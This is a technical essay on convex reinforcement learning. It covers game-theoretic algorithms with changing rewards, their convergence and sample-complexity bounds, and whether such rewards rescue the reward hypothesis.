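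By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first, so there is a best choice of costs, λ*. But giving the agent −λ* as a fixed reward may not lead it to the goal. In the 70/30 example, λ* is 0, so every policy is equally good under that reward. This is the scalarization fallacy again, in the same form as the multiplier of 1 in the L and R environment.

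Zahavy and colleagues therefore have the players play repeated rounds, adapting Abernethy and Wang's 2017 algorithm for general convex problems. In round k, the cost player sets λᵏ from all the occupancy measures so far. The policy player receives the reward −λᵏ and responds with a policy, whose occupancy measure is dᵏ. After K rounds, the algorithm returns d̄, the average of d¹ to dᴷ.

The gradient rule is a strategy for the cost player called Follow the Leader. In each round, the cost player picks the λ that would have done best against all the earlier policies taken together. That λ maximizes λ·d̄ − f*(λ), where d̄ is the average so far, and it equals the slope of f at d̄. The agent plays best response, meaning it solves the current reward problem completely. Together, the two strategies are the same as the Frank-Wolfe algorithm (1956), which minimizes a convex function by repeatedly stepping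 toward the corner of the allowed region that looks best from the current point. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) derives the same correspondence and shows that giving round t weight t in the average, so that later rounds matter more, removes a logarithmic factor from the proven rate.

### Why the average approaches the goal

The proof depends on regret, which compares a player's choices with the best single choice in hindsight. A player's average regret after K rounds is its average loss minus the average loss it would have had by making the best single choice in every round. The policy player's loss in round k is L(dᵏ, λᵏ), and the cost player's loss is minus that amount. The argument has four steps:

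1. The value of f at the average, f(d̄), is the largest value of L(d̄, λ) over all λ, because f is the upper edge of its tangent lines.
2. L is linear in d, so L(d̄, λ) is the average of L(dᵏ, λ) over the rounds. Its largest value is what the cost player would have gained with the best single λ. This exceeds what the cost player did gain by its average regret.
3. The cost player's gain is the policy player's loss. That loss exceeds the loss of the best single policy by the policy player's average regret.
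4. Let d* be the occupancy measure that minimizes f. The best single policy loses no more than d* would have lost, and L(d*, λ) is at most f(d*) for every λ.

Together, these steps show that f(d̄) exceeds the optimum f(d*) by at most the sum of the two average regrets. This bound holds well beyond reinforcement learning. *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) proves that the two players' average choices form an approximate equilibrium whose error is this sum. A lemma in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) shows that an equilibrium with error ε gives a point where f is within ε of its minimum.

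In the ten rounds above, the cost player's average regret is 0.095 and the policy player's is −0.073. The bound is therefore 0.022, while the actual gap is zero. The policy player's regret can be negative because it knows the current reward before it acts. A player that always gives the best response never has positive regret.

The guarantee then depends on how fast the cost player's regret falls. Under standard assumptions, Follow the Leader has an average regret of at most c/√K for some constant c. Online mirror descent, which adjusts the previous costs a little in each round instead of recomputing them, has a bound of the same form. If the policy player's regret falls at that rate too, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed gap. The 70/30 example does much better than this because f is strongly curved and the environment is tiny.

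A variant called fully corrective Frank-Wolfe is faster still. After each round it chooses new weights for all the policies so far, whereas the basic method counts every round equally. For the 70/30 goal it would finish after two rounds, because by then the agent has played both "always first" and "always second", and the algorithm can give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For strongly convex, smooth f, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. But the variant gains this speed by relying more on the reweighting step, which doesn't maximize reward.

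### Rewards for exploration, imitation and limits

The rule gives recognizable rewards for the other convex goals. For maximum entropy, the reward for a state-action pair is −log d̄(s, a) − 1, so rare behavior gets a higher reward. The reward is about 3.6 for a pair that has occupied 1% of the agent's time and −0.3 for one that has occupied half of it. For imitation, the reward is 2(d_E − d̄), which is positive wherever the expert spends more time than the agent has so far. Abbeel and Ng used this reward, without the factor of two, to learn from demonstrations in 2004. Zahavy and colleagues point out that one of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms is essentially Frank-Wolfe. The other is exactly the fully corrective variant of Frank-Wolfe.

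Goals with limits need a different cost player, because f is infinite where a limit is broken and has no slope there. The usual choice is mirror descent on the multiplier λ in the combined reward r₀ + λr₁. The multiplier rises after a round that breaks the limit and falls after a round that meets it with room to spare.

In the L and R environment, where the agent should stay in L with probability 0.75, a changing multiplier resolves the tie that a fixed one leaves. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.95 and falls after each round by half of the return under r₁, so a negative return raises it. At 0.95 the best response is to always move, which has a return of −0.6 under r₁, so the multiplier rises to 1.25. The best response is then to always stay, which has a return of 0.2, so the multiplier falls to 1.15, then 1.05, then back to 0.95. This cycle repeats every four rounds, with one round of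 moving and three of staying. On average the agent stays 75% of the time, earns 0.4 under r₀ and exactly meets the limit. The multiplier doesn't need to be right in any single round, because its changes divide the rounds in the correct proportion.

Zahavy and colleagues also describe how to handle limits on any convex function of the occupancy measure, not just on a return. They add costs for each limit, so the agent still faces one combined reward at a time.

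### How much experience the agent needs

A bound on the number of rounds is a poor guide to how much experience the agent needs, because it has to learn something about its environment in each round. Solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, or steps of experience. Zahavy and colleagues use this to bound the total number of samples for two kinds of policy player.

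The first kind of policy player solves each round's problem approximately, to within 1/k in round k. Ignoring logarithms, about 1/ε rounds are enough if the cost player's total regret stays bounded, and round k takes about k² samples, so the total is roughly 1/ε³ samples. If the cost player's average regret after K rounds falls only as 1/√K, the total is about 1/ε⁴. The second kind makes a single update per round. Zahavy and colleagues use UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and acts as if the most favorable ones were true. They change it to use the known current reward and recompute its policy at every step. The total then falls to about 1/ε², the same dependence on ε as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Making the result ten times more accurate takes about 100 times as much experience at 1/ε², 1,000 times at 1/ε³ and 10,000 times at 1/ε⁴.

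These bounds assume an oracle cost player, which is given the true occupancy measure of each policy. A real cost player has to estimate it from what the agent did, which also takes samples. Zahavy and colleagues note that an algorithm that estimates each policy's occupancy measure from fresh data needs about 1/ε³ trajectories. They conjectured that reusing old data to learn the transition probabilities would restore 1/ε². Their bound also grows with 1/δ², where δ is the permitted probability of failure, though they expect log(1/δ) to be possible.

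### Doing without the oracle

Later work has largely removed this assumption. In *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues study an agent that acts in episodes of fixed length and starts without knowing the transition probabilities. After each episode, their algorithm updates its estimate of these probabilities by counting the transitions it observed. It then uses the estimate to compute the latest policy's occupancy measure and the gradient of f at that measure.

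The gradient alone is not enough, because the estimate is poor wherever the agent has rarely been. A better policy might pass through those states, and the algorithm would lack the data to find it. So Moreno and colleagues add an exploration bonus for each state-action pair, inversely proportional to the square root of its number of visits. The agent then maximizes a signal with two changing parts, one based on the goal and the other on how little it knows about the environment. With this bonus, total regret over T episodes grows as √T, up to logarithms, even if the goal changes from episode to episode. If the goal stays the same, getting within ε of the optimum takes about 1/ε² episodes. This is the rate Zahavy and colleagues had conjectured, though in a setting with fixed-length episodes.

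Moreno and colleagues also consider a learner that observes only the value of f after each episode, not the function itself. The learner can estimate the slope by varying its policy slightly in a random direction and observing the resulting value. This gives the cost player enough to work from, but it learns much less efficiently than if it knew f. Total regret grows as T^(3/4), so reaching an average regret of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes. The proof also assumes either that the learner knows the transition probabilities or that every state can be reached from every other in one step with some minimum probability.

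Counting visits is impractical when there are too many states. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, instead assume that known features of each state and action, combined with a comparatively small table of unknown numbers, describe the environment's transitions. Their algorithm estimates occupancy measures from these features and again uses the gradient as the reward. If it collects fresh trajectories for each new policy, it needs about 1/ε⁴ trajectories. If it reuses old ones, it needs about 1/ε², up to an error from restricting the agent to a manageable class of policies. Lin and colleagues report that both rates match those of ordinary reinforcement learning under similar assumptions.

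The constants still depend on the goal. Lin and colleagues require f to be smooth. Entropy is not smooth, because its slope becomes infinite for a pair that the agent never visits. They avoid this by adding a small number τ to each share, but part of their bound then grows as 1/τ². They also need the reward for each pair to depend only on the time spent on that pair, or on a limited number of pairs. Otherwise the algorithm might have to go through every state to compute a single reward.

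| Result | What the method knows about occupancy | Experience for a gap of ε, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Zahavy and colleagues, approximate best response | True occupancy, from an oracle | 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ samples |
| Zahavy and colleagues, UCRL2 | True occupancy, from an oracle | 1/ε² samples |
| Moreno and colleagues, f revealed | Estimate from visit counts | 1/ε² episodes |
| Moreno and colleagues, only the value of f revealed | Estimate from visit counts, or computed from known transitions | 1/ε⁴ episodes |
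| Lin and colleagues, fresh data | Estimate from features | 1/ε⁴ trajectories |
| Lin and colleagues, reused data | Estimate from features | 1/ε² trajectories |

Unlike the ten-round run, the newer algorithms set the reward using the gradient at the latest policy's occupancy measure, not at the average of all policies so far. With a full best response in each round, this would fail on the 70/30 goal. The reward would favor the second action after "always first" and the first action after "always second", so the average would stay near 50%. Gradual updates avoid the problem. Lin and colleagues multiply the probability of each action by an exponential of its estimated value and rescale. Starting from an even split in the 70/30 example, with a step size of 1, this gives the first action probabilities of 0.599, 0.646 and 0.670 in the next three rounds. The current policy now chooses randomly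 between the actions and approaches 70% without averaging. In general, though, Lin and colleagues prove their guarantee for a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so their method still relies on averaging.

Another way to picture the average is as the behavior of a crowd. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) contrasts the two-player game with work by Geist and colleagues, who treat convex goals as a kind of mean-field game, a game among a very large population. In the 70/30 example, each member of the crowd would stick to one action, and the reward would depend on what the crowd as a whole does. When 70% take the first action, both actions earn zero, so nobody gains by switching.

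### When averaging or convexity fails

If f is not convex, the game is still well defined because f* is always convex, but the tangent lines reconstruct the highest convex function that lies nowhere above f, rather than f itself. Zahavy and colleagues show that the equilibrium value of the game is then a lower bound on the best achievable f, and the value of f at the returned average is an upper bound.

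Suppose the agent in the one-state example should always take the same action, but it doesn't matter which. We can use f = x(1 − x), which is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The highest convex function below it between 0 and 1 is zero everywhere, so every share is optimal in the game, including 50%. If the algorithm returns 50%, the designer learns only that the lowest possible value of f is between 0 and 0.25, and more rounds may not narrow that range.

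Researchers still use changing rewards for goals of this kind. DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") is a popular method for teaching an agent several skills that lead it to different states. A classifier guesses from the current state which skill the agent is using, and the agent earns more reward when the skill is easier to guess. Zahavy and colleagues show that this reward follows from applying the gradient rule to a measure of how much the skills' occupancy measures differ. The measure is convex, but DIAYN maximizes it, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. GAIL, a method for imitating an expert, minimizes the same measure between the agent and the expert, so the theorem applies.

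Averaging can fail when several agents learn together, because the occupancy measures they can achieve jointly do not form a convex set. The average of two achievable combinations may be one that no set of independent policies produces, so the second step of the single-agent proof has no direct counterpart. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Convex Markov Games*, where each agent has a convex goal of its own. They prove that equilibria exist, meaning sets of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. To look for one, they use gradient descent on an upper bound for how much any agent could gain by deviating. They report that this works well in their experiments, but it has no convergence guarantee.

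### Experiments in small environments

Zahavy and colleagues tested their method in 2021 on Deep Sea, a standard environment in which an agent must take exactly the right sequence of actions to find the only positive reward. The agent's goal was to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the entropy of its occupancy measure above half the maximum. The policy player was Impala, a widely used deep reinforcement learning agent. The cost player used the follow-the-leader algorithm and estimated occupancy by counting state visits.

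Impala alone performed poorly. With the entropy limit, it did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, an agent that trains several value estimates and explores using their disagreement. This surprised Zahavy and colleagues, since their agent has no such way of handling uncertainty. The limit evidently helped by making the agent visit states it would otherwise have ignored. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept, with a basic agent, no tuning and simple grid worlds. They also acknowledge that the policy player must be able to solve any hard exploration problem that the cost player's rewards create. The result shows that a deep learning agent can work with a changing reward, but it is weak evidence about larger problems, where the occupancy measure is much harder to estimate.

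Moreno and colleagues isolated the effect of the exploration bonus by comparing their algorithm with an earlier one that has no bonus. They used an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, with episodes of 40 steps. In one task, the agent had to spread its final position over three targets, and the algorithm with the bonus achieved this much faster. In the other, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding certain cells. The algorithm with the bonus did both, while the earlier one had not reached the target after 1,000 rounds. The objective in this second task was the reward minus the squared time spent in those cells, so the agent faced a growing penalty rather than a strict limit.

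## Does the changing reward state the task, or only help to solve it?

An agent that only maximizes its current reward can reach a convex goal if a cost player keeps resetting that reward. One can take this to show that scalar reward can express such goals after all, provided the reward may change. That would rescue the specification claim in a modified form. But one can also hold that someone has already stated the task in another form, and that the changing reward only helps to solve it. In that case the specification claim is still refuted, and the result supports only the method claim.

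To choose between them, we need an account of when a reward states a task. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow one from linguistics, treating reward as syntax, like the words of a sentence. A reward of 7 means nothing without a rule that turns rewards into an ordering of policies. The usual rule is to discount the rewards, add them up, take the expectation and prefer the policy with the larger result. These results matter only for the ordering they give, since doubling every reward changes them but not which policy is better. On this account, a reward states a task if, together with a fixed rule, it orders policies as the task does. The question is then which rule, if any, makes a changing reward order policies as f does, and whether following that rule still counts as maximizing a scalar reward.

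### The case for each reading

The vindication reading starts with the agent, which in every round of the game receives one number per state-action pair and maximizes the expected sum. It doesn't need to know f, or even that the goal is convex. Zahavy and colleagues argue that any reinforcement learning algorithm that eventually solves each round's problem will work in principle, but they make no claim about efficiency. When f is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the cost player sets the same reward in every round.

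Sutton's phrase "a received scalar signal" also doesn't require the numbers to stay the same. Nobody can write down the sequence of rewards before the agent acts, but a designer can write down the rule that produces them. In the 70/30 example, the rule gives a reward of 1.4 − 2x̄ for the first action and 0 for the second, where x̄ is the share of first actions so far. A cost player is a program that produces rewards. Abel and Ho mention work by Davidson and colleagues that treats goals as such programs, and they see this work as consistent with Sutton's hypothesis.

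The tool reading starts from the fact that the cost player computes each reward from what the agent has already done, so the same action can earn different rewards for reasons unrelated to the task. In the ten-round run, both rewards were zero in round 1 and the agent took the first action, which made the reward for that action −0.6 in round 2. If the agent had broken the tie the other way, the reward for the first action would have been +1.4. The designer wants the same behavior in both cases, but the rewards have opposite signs.

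The cost player also can't compute anything without f, which sets both the target of 0.7 and the size of the penalty for missing it. Anyone who can supply f has therefore already stated the goal. A designer who wants to change the target from 0.7 to 0.4 changes the cost player, not the agent. Similarly, a boiler that responds only to "on" and "off" can keep a room at 20 degrees, but that temperature is set on the thermostat.

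### Who holds these readings?

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* makes a claim about algorithms, and its main text never discusses the hypothesis about intelligence that Silver and his colleagues put forward in *Reward is Enough*. Its title still suggests the vindication reading, and the two papers are closely linked. Satinder Singh co-wrote both, and Zahavy and colleagues thank Doina Precup, another author of *Reward is Enough*, for her comments. Nobody seems to have defended the vindication reading outright in print.

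The view that the changing reward only helps to solve the task, or something close to it, is easier to find. Szepesvári took this view of constrained problems in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, writing that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting". In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) write that applications such as imitation, exploration and risk-averse goals "do not fall into the scalar formulation". *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* presents convex goals as an extension of what scalar rewards can express. According to that paper, the extension can order policies but still can't order individual trajectories.

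The most explicit statement is in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025). Its example is an animal that should gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget. The best policy may be to forage half the time, and the paper concludes that no scalar reward maximized in expectation can represent such a goal. According to the paper, having several drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

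These passages are limited evidence on this question. They all concern fixed rewards, and Zahavy and colleagues agree that fixed rewards fail. None of the passages considers whether a changing reward would count as stating the goal. The ten-round run offers a way to test that.

### Replaying the ten rounds

If the changing reward states the task, it should still do so after the run ends. Suppose a designer saves the ten rewards from the run and gives them to a new agent, without the cost player. The figures that follow are calculated from the 70/30 example, not taken from a published result.

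Over the ten rounds, the rewards for the first action add up to about +0.22, while the second action earns 0 in every round. The unchanging policy that earns the most is therefore to always take the first action, which has an f of 0.09. The policy that meets the goal, taking the first action 70% of the time, earns only 0.155. An unchanging policy earns the same total from ten different rewards as from ten copies of their average, which here is 0.022 for the first action and 0 for the second. That average is a fixed reward, and no fixed reward can make the 70% policy the only best one. The best unchanging policy also depends on when the recording stops. After six rounds the total for the first action is −0.03, so always taking the second action earns the most.

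A policy that can vary from round to round does much better. It takes the first action when the recorded reward is positive and the second when it is negative, and earns 0.95 in total. This reproduces the original run in rounds 2 to 10. Round 1 is a tie, so the share is 70% or 60%, depending on how the agent breaks it.

That supports the vindication reading only weakly, because the recorded rewards work only if the agent doesn't deviate from the recorded actions. Suppose the agent takes the second action by mistake in round 3. In the replay, nothing corrects the error, and the first action's share ends at 60% instead of 70%. With the cost player present, the reward for the first action rises after the mistake, the agent takes that action in each of the next four rounds, and its share after ten rounds is exactly 70%.

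The recorded multipliers show the same weakness when the environment changes. In the L and R environment, the recorded cycle makes the agent stay 75% of the time, which is right when it starts in L with probability 0.8. If that probability is 0.6, the agent should stay only a third of the time, and following the recording gives it a return of 0.55 when it could get 0.8. The live rule, with the same starting value and step size, settles into a cycle of 0.95, 1.05 and 0.85, which makes the agent stay a third of the time, as it should.

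The recorded rewards contain one solution for one environment, whereas the rule that produced them adapts to mistakes and new circumstances, so if anything on the reward side states the task, it is the rule.

### An agent that plans ahead

The obvious way to give the rule a meaning is to say, as usual, that the better policy earns more reward in total. So far the agent has treated each reward as given, but an agent that knew the rule and maximized its total over all the rounds would take into account that its actions now affect its later rewards.

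Under the rule in the ten-round run, such an agent should take the first action only in the final rounds. Suppose it takes the first action in one round and the second action in the next. If it swaps them, its record afterwards is the same, but the first action now comes when its share so far is the same or lower, so the agent earns at least as much. Over ten rounds, the best plan is to take the second action five times and then the first action five times. The last five rewards are 1.4, 1.07, 0.83, 0.65 and 0.51, which add up to 4.46, nearly five times the 0.95 earned by the agent that played round by round. The planner's share of first actions ends at 50%, not 70%.

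More rounds don't help. Suppose the agent switches to the first action after a fraction τ of a long run. At a later point t, also measured as a fraction of the run, its share of first actions is (t − τ)/t, and the reward is 2τ/t − 0.6. Adding this up from τ to the end gives an average per round of −0.6(1 − τ) − 2τ ln τ. This is largest when ln τ = −0.7, so the best time to switch is after 49.7% of the rounds. Switching then earns about 0.39 per round, while playing round by round earns about zero.

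This does not depend on the second action always earning exactly zero. For an expert who takes the first action 70% of the time, the reward that Abbeel and Ng used for imitation gives 0.7 − x̄ for the first action and x̄ − 0.7 for the second. The difference between the two rewards is the same as before, so an agent that plays round by round behaves identically under both rules.

An agent that plans ahead doesn't. Taking the second action now gives a negative reward while the share is below 70%, so reducing the share to zero is no longer worthwhile. The best plan is to alternate between the actions for a fraction τ of the rounds, and then take only the first. Alternating earns about zero, because rewards of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel out, but it holds the share at 50%, where the reward for the first action is 0.2. The average reward per round is −0.3(1 − τ) − (τ/2) ln τ, which is largest when ln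 τ = −0.4, meaning the agent switches after 67% of the rounds.

| Agent | Reward for first and second action | Behavior over a long run | Average reward per round | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays round by round | Either rule | Corrects the share after each round | About 0 | 70% |
| Plans ahead | 1.4 − 2x̄ and 0 | Second action for 49.7% of the rounds, then the first | 0.39 | 50.3% |
| Plans ahead | 0.7 − x̄ and x̄ − 0.7 | Alternates for 67% of the rounds, then takes the first | 0.035 | 66.5% |

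The miss in the last row is only 3.5 percentage points, but it doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. The two rules also lead to different behavior, although they come from the same goal. If we read these rewards as instructions to earn as much as possible over the whole run, they would state two different tasks, neither of which is the 70/30 goal.

### Why the convergence theorem still holds

These results are consistent with the theorem that the average policy approaches the goal, because the theorem assumes that the policy player's average regret falls toward zero, and the planner's does not. Under Abbeel and Ng's rule, always taking the first action would have earned 0.169 per round on the rewards the planner faced. The planner earned 0.035, so its regret stays at about 0.134 per round however long the run is. Under the rule from the ten-round run, the regret is about 0.70 per round.

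Regret is a strange measure here, because the rewards of 1.4 were available only because the agent had avoided the first action. The behavior that earns the planner more also gives it a high regret. The theorem therefore covers agents that are good at maximizing each reward as it comes, but it can exclude an agent that is better at maximizing reward overall. The claim that any reinforcement learning algorithm will do holds for algorithms that solve each round's problem separately. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent's horizon extends over several rounds and it can learn how its behavior affects the cost player.

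Szepesvári reports another limit on the choice of algorithms. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the agent should take the first action as rarely as possible, but at least half the time. Both the policy and the multiplier changed gradually. When the multiplier adjusted faster, the policy settled on the right share, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy adjusted faster, it kept swinging between always taking the first action and never taking it. He noted that nearly all the papers on constrained problems that used two speeds had made the policy the faster of the two. Using a standard algorithm to solve each round completely also makes the policy adjust faster. The algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues averages over the resulting swings.

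### A set of rewards judged by the worst case

Robust decision-making offers a better candidate for the missing rule. The designer knows only a set of rewards that contains the true one, scores each policy by its lowest return under any reward in the set, and chooses the policy with the best score. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. A policy that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case return proportional to the smaller of x and 1 − x, so the best policy takes each action with probability 1/2. Optimizing for the worst case can therefore require randomness, which a single fixed reward never does.

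The 70/30 goal fits this form with only two fixed rewards. Reward A gives 0.3 for the first action and −0.7 for the second, and reward B gives −0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second.

| Share of first actions | Return under A | Return under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The worst case is minus the distance from 70%, and f is the square of that distance, so the two give the same ranking of policies. Neither reward depends on what the agent has done, and the designer can write both down in advance.

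The same construction works for convex goals in general. Each list of costs λ in the game gives a fixed reward that pays f*(λ) − λ(s, a) for each state-action pair. The shares of time d add up to one, so the return under this reward is f*(λ) − λ·d. The smallest such return over all λ is −f(d), so maximizing the worst case over these rewards is the same as minimizing f. For constrained goals, the multipliers must be able to grow without limit, so that a policy that breaks the constraint has a worst case of minus infinity.

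If the set states the task, the changing reward is only one way to solve it. Grand-Clément shows that for a finite set of rewards and a known environment, a linear program finds the best policy directly. In the 70/30 example, the program finds the largest t that is at most x − 0.7 and at most 0.7 − x, which is t = 0 at x = 0.7. It does this without rounds, a cost player or a changing reward. This is strong evidence that the changing reward is a tool, because a designer can replace it with another method while the task stays the same.

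Planning ahead also can't exploit the worst case. The planner exploited a cost player that follows a predictable rule and lags behind the agent's behavior. A worst-case score applies the least favorable reward to the whole run, so an agent that takes the first action half the time scores −0.2, whatever the order of its actions.

Grand-Clément does find one way for an agent to beat a worst case, which is to learn from the rewards it observes. In his example the true reward never changes, and an agent that sees its rewards can identify it in one step and then always take the action that gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 9.5, while the best policy that ignores the observed rewards gets 5. In the 70/30 example, an agent that took the first action and saw +0.3 would know that the true reward was A and never take the second action. This advantage disappears if the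 set also contains every mixture of its members. Half of A plus half of B gives zero reward for both actions, so the agent can't learn or gain anything, and Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy is then optimal even for an agent that observes its rewards.

This partly supports the vindication reading, because convex goals do have a fixed specification made up entirely of scalar rewards. But that specification ranks policies by comparing their worst cases, not their expected sums. This difference caused the original problem, because under an expected sum no mixture can score higher than both of its parts. Here, always taking the first action scores −0.3, always taking the second scores −0.7, and a 70/30 mixture of the two scores 0.

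### A reward that depends on the crowd

Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, offer another way to give the changing reward a fixed meaning. Concave utility goals are convex goals written as maximizing a concave function instead of minimizing a convex one. Geist and colleagues point out that such goals invalidate the classical Bellman equations, which most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on. These equations define the value of a state as the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. That only works if the reward for a step doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere.

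In the mean-field game, the reward for a state-action pair depends on the pair and on the whole population's occupancy measure d. It equals minus the slope of f at d. In the 70/30 example, the first action gives a reward of 1.4 − 2x when a share x of the population takes it. At 60% the reward is +0.2, and members who take the second action gain by switching to the first. At 80% it is −0.2, and members who take the first action gain by switching to the second. The only Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching, is at 70%. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* notes that finding such an equilibrium amounts to solving the convex problem.

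If d minimizes f, then moving slightly from d toward any other occupancy measure can't lower f, so no other policy earns more under the reward that d produces. If f is convex, the converse also holds, so d minimizes f whenever no other policy earns more under that reward.

This rule has an advantage over the recorded sequence because it is fixed, does not refer to rounds, and, together with the idea of equilibrium, singles out the right behavior. But it requires a reward that takes the population's behavior as an extra argument, which differs substantially from the fixed reward in the specification claim.

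The equilibrium also doesn't maximize the population's average reward. At 70% every member earns zero, but if only 35% took the first action, those members would earn 0.7 each and the population would average 0.245. The members don't reach that outcome because each is too small to affect x and takes the reward as given, like a seller in a competitive market. The agent that plans ahead is more like a monopolist, who knows that holding back supply raises the price. Both face the same reward rule, but only the population, whose members can't individually affect the reward, reaches the goal.

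The mean-field view also affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behavior. If an agent takes the first action 70% of the time, the standard method can only assign both actions the same reward, since no other fixed reward makes that behavior optimal, and this reveals nothing about the goal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) confirms that standard methods don't directly apply to agents trained on such goals. It instead uses the equivalence to mean-field games to characterize the possible rewards as those under which the observed behavior is an equilibrium.

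### Paying the agent the whole score

The vindication reading has one more possible defence. The agent's reward leaves out the f*(λ) term of the game's payoff. This is harmless when the agent treats each round separately, but it matters over several rounds, because the agent's actions then determine later values of λ.

Suppose the designer adds f*(λ) to the reward for both actions. With the rule from the ten-round run, this term equals x̄² − 0.49, which is negative whenever the share of first actions is below 70%. Keeping the share low to raise the reward now brings a penalty. The planner that took the second action five times and the first action five times earned 4.46 without the extra term and earns 0.49 with it. The agent that plays round by round still earns 0.95.

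The trick stops working in a long run, because the average payment approaches −f at the final share. The payment in round k is minus the height, at the new policy, of the tangent line that touches f at the average so far. That height nearly equals the amount by which k times f at the average grows in that round. Over all K rounds, this growth adds up to K times f at the final average. The approximation errors add up to something on the order of log K, so their effect on the average payment vanishes as K grows. An agent that maximizes its total payment therefore can't do better in the long run than to end at 70%, and the same argument works for any smooth convex f.

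This single rule produces a scalar signal, and an agent that maximizes the sum of that signal reaches the goal, even if it plans ahead. This comes closer to Sutton's wording than anything else in the game. It is less of a discovery than it may seem, though, because the designer splits −f into rewards given step by step, much as Bowling and colleagues turn any utility over histories into a reward by rewarding each increase as it occurs. These rewards depend on the average of everything the agent has done so far, so the agent can plan for them only if it can keep track of that average.

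## Can the dependence on the past be moved into the state?

The rules that came closest to stating the 70/30 goal all based the reward on what the agent had done so far, whereas a fixed reward can depend only on the current state and action. But the designer chooses what the state includes, and if it includes a record of the past, a reward that depends on that record is an ordinary fixed reward. Researchers call this state augmentation, and it is the strongest repair for the specification claim.

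*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives a simple case in which rewards differ between odd and even steps. An agent that can't tell whether a step is odd or even faces a changing reward. Adding that information to the state makes the reward fixed.

### Sixty-six states instead of one

We can do the same for ten rounds of the 70/30 example. The state is the number of rounds played so far and the number of those rounds in which the first action was chosen. After t rounds that second number can be anything from 0 to t, so there are 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 states instead of one. The reward is zero in the first nine rounds and −(n/10 − 0.7)² in the tenth, where n is the number of times the first action was chosen in all ten rounds.

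An ordinary algorithm can solve this problem by working backwards. After nine rounds with six first actions, the first action is better because it earns 0 and the second earns −0.01. With seven first actions, the second is better. With five, the best the agent can do is finish on six and earn −0.01. Repeating this for earlier rounds shows that the agent can still finish on exactly seven from 32 of the 66 states, those with at most seven first actions and at most three second actions. Any policy that stays among these states is optimal, and 120 different orders of actions do so.

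This reward avoids several problems of the changing reward. It needs no cost player, and a single policy meets the goal without averaging. An agent that takes the wrong action in round 3 can make up for it later, because the state shows how many first actions it still needs. Planning ahead is no longer a problem either, since the task requires it.

State augmentation turns almost any rule into a fixed reward, but the designer still has to choose a reward on the larger state that matches the goal. For example, the cost player's rule, which gives a reward of 1.4 − 2x̄ for the first action, also becomes a fixed reward on the 66 states. The policy that earns the most from it is the planner's, which ends at 50%.

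### What the repair changes

The final reward depends on each run's share of first actions, so it represents the goal under the realized criterion. The convex goal uses the expected criterion, and the two criteria can rank policies in opposite orders. In a run of one round, the random 70/30 policy has a loss (the value of f) of 0 under the expected criterion and 0.21 under the realized one. Always taking the first action has a loss of 0.09 under both.

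Over n rounds, the random policy's realized loss is the variance of its share, 0.21/n.

| Rounds | 70/30 coin each round, expected loss | 70/30 coin each round, realized loss | Always first, either loss | Lowest realized loss with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0021 | 0.09 | 0 |

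With three or more rounds, both criteria rank the coin above always taking the first action. But over ten rounds, the expected criterion ranks the coin and a policy that counts to seven equally, while the realized criterion ranks counting higher.

For a convex f, the realized loss is never lower than the expected loss. A policy that meets the goal perfectly in every run therefore also meets it on average, and the repaired reward is only stricter. But when no policy can meet the goal in every run, the repaired reward can lose the goal. With the maximum-entropy goal, one state and one round, for example, each run contains a single action, so its entropy is zero whatever the agent does. Choosing actions uniformly at random is best under the expected criterion, but all policies tie under the realized criterion.

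Moving a limit into the state can change the limit too. In the L and R environment, the best policy that respects the limit on average has a return of 0.4 under r₀. If the limit must hold in every run, the agent can never leave L, and its return falls to 0.2. A softer penalty changes the goal again. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds accumulated costs to the state and penalizes every run that breaks a limit. Depending on how the designer sets the penalty, this amounts to a limit on value at risk, the cost that runs exceed only with a given small probability, or on conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs. Neither is the same as a limit on the average cost over all runs.

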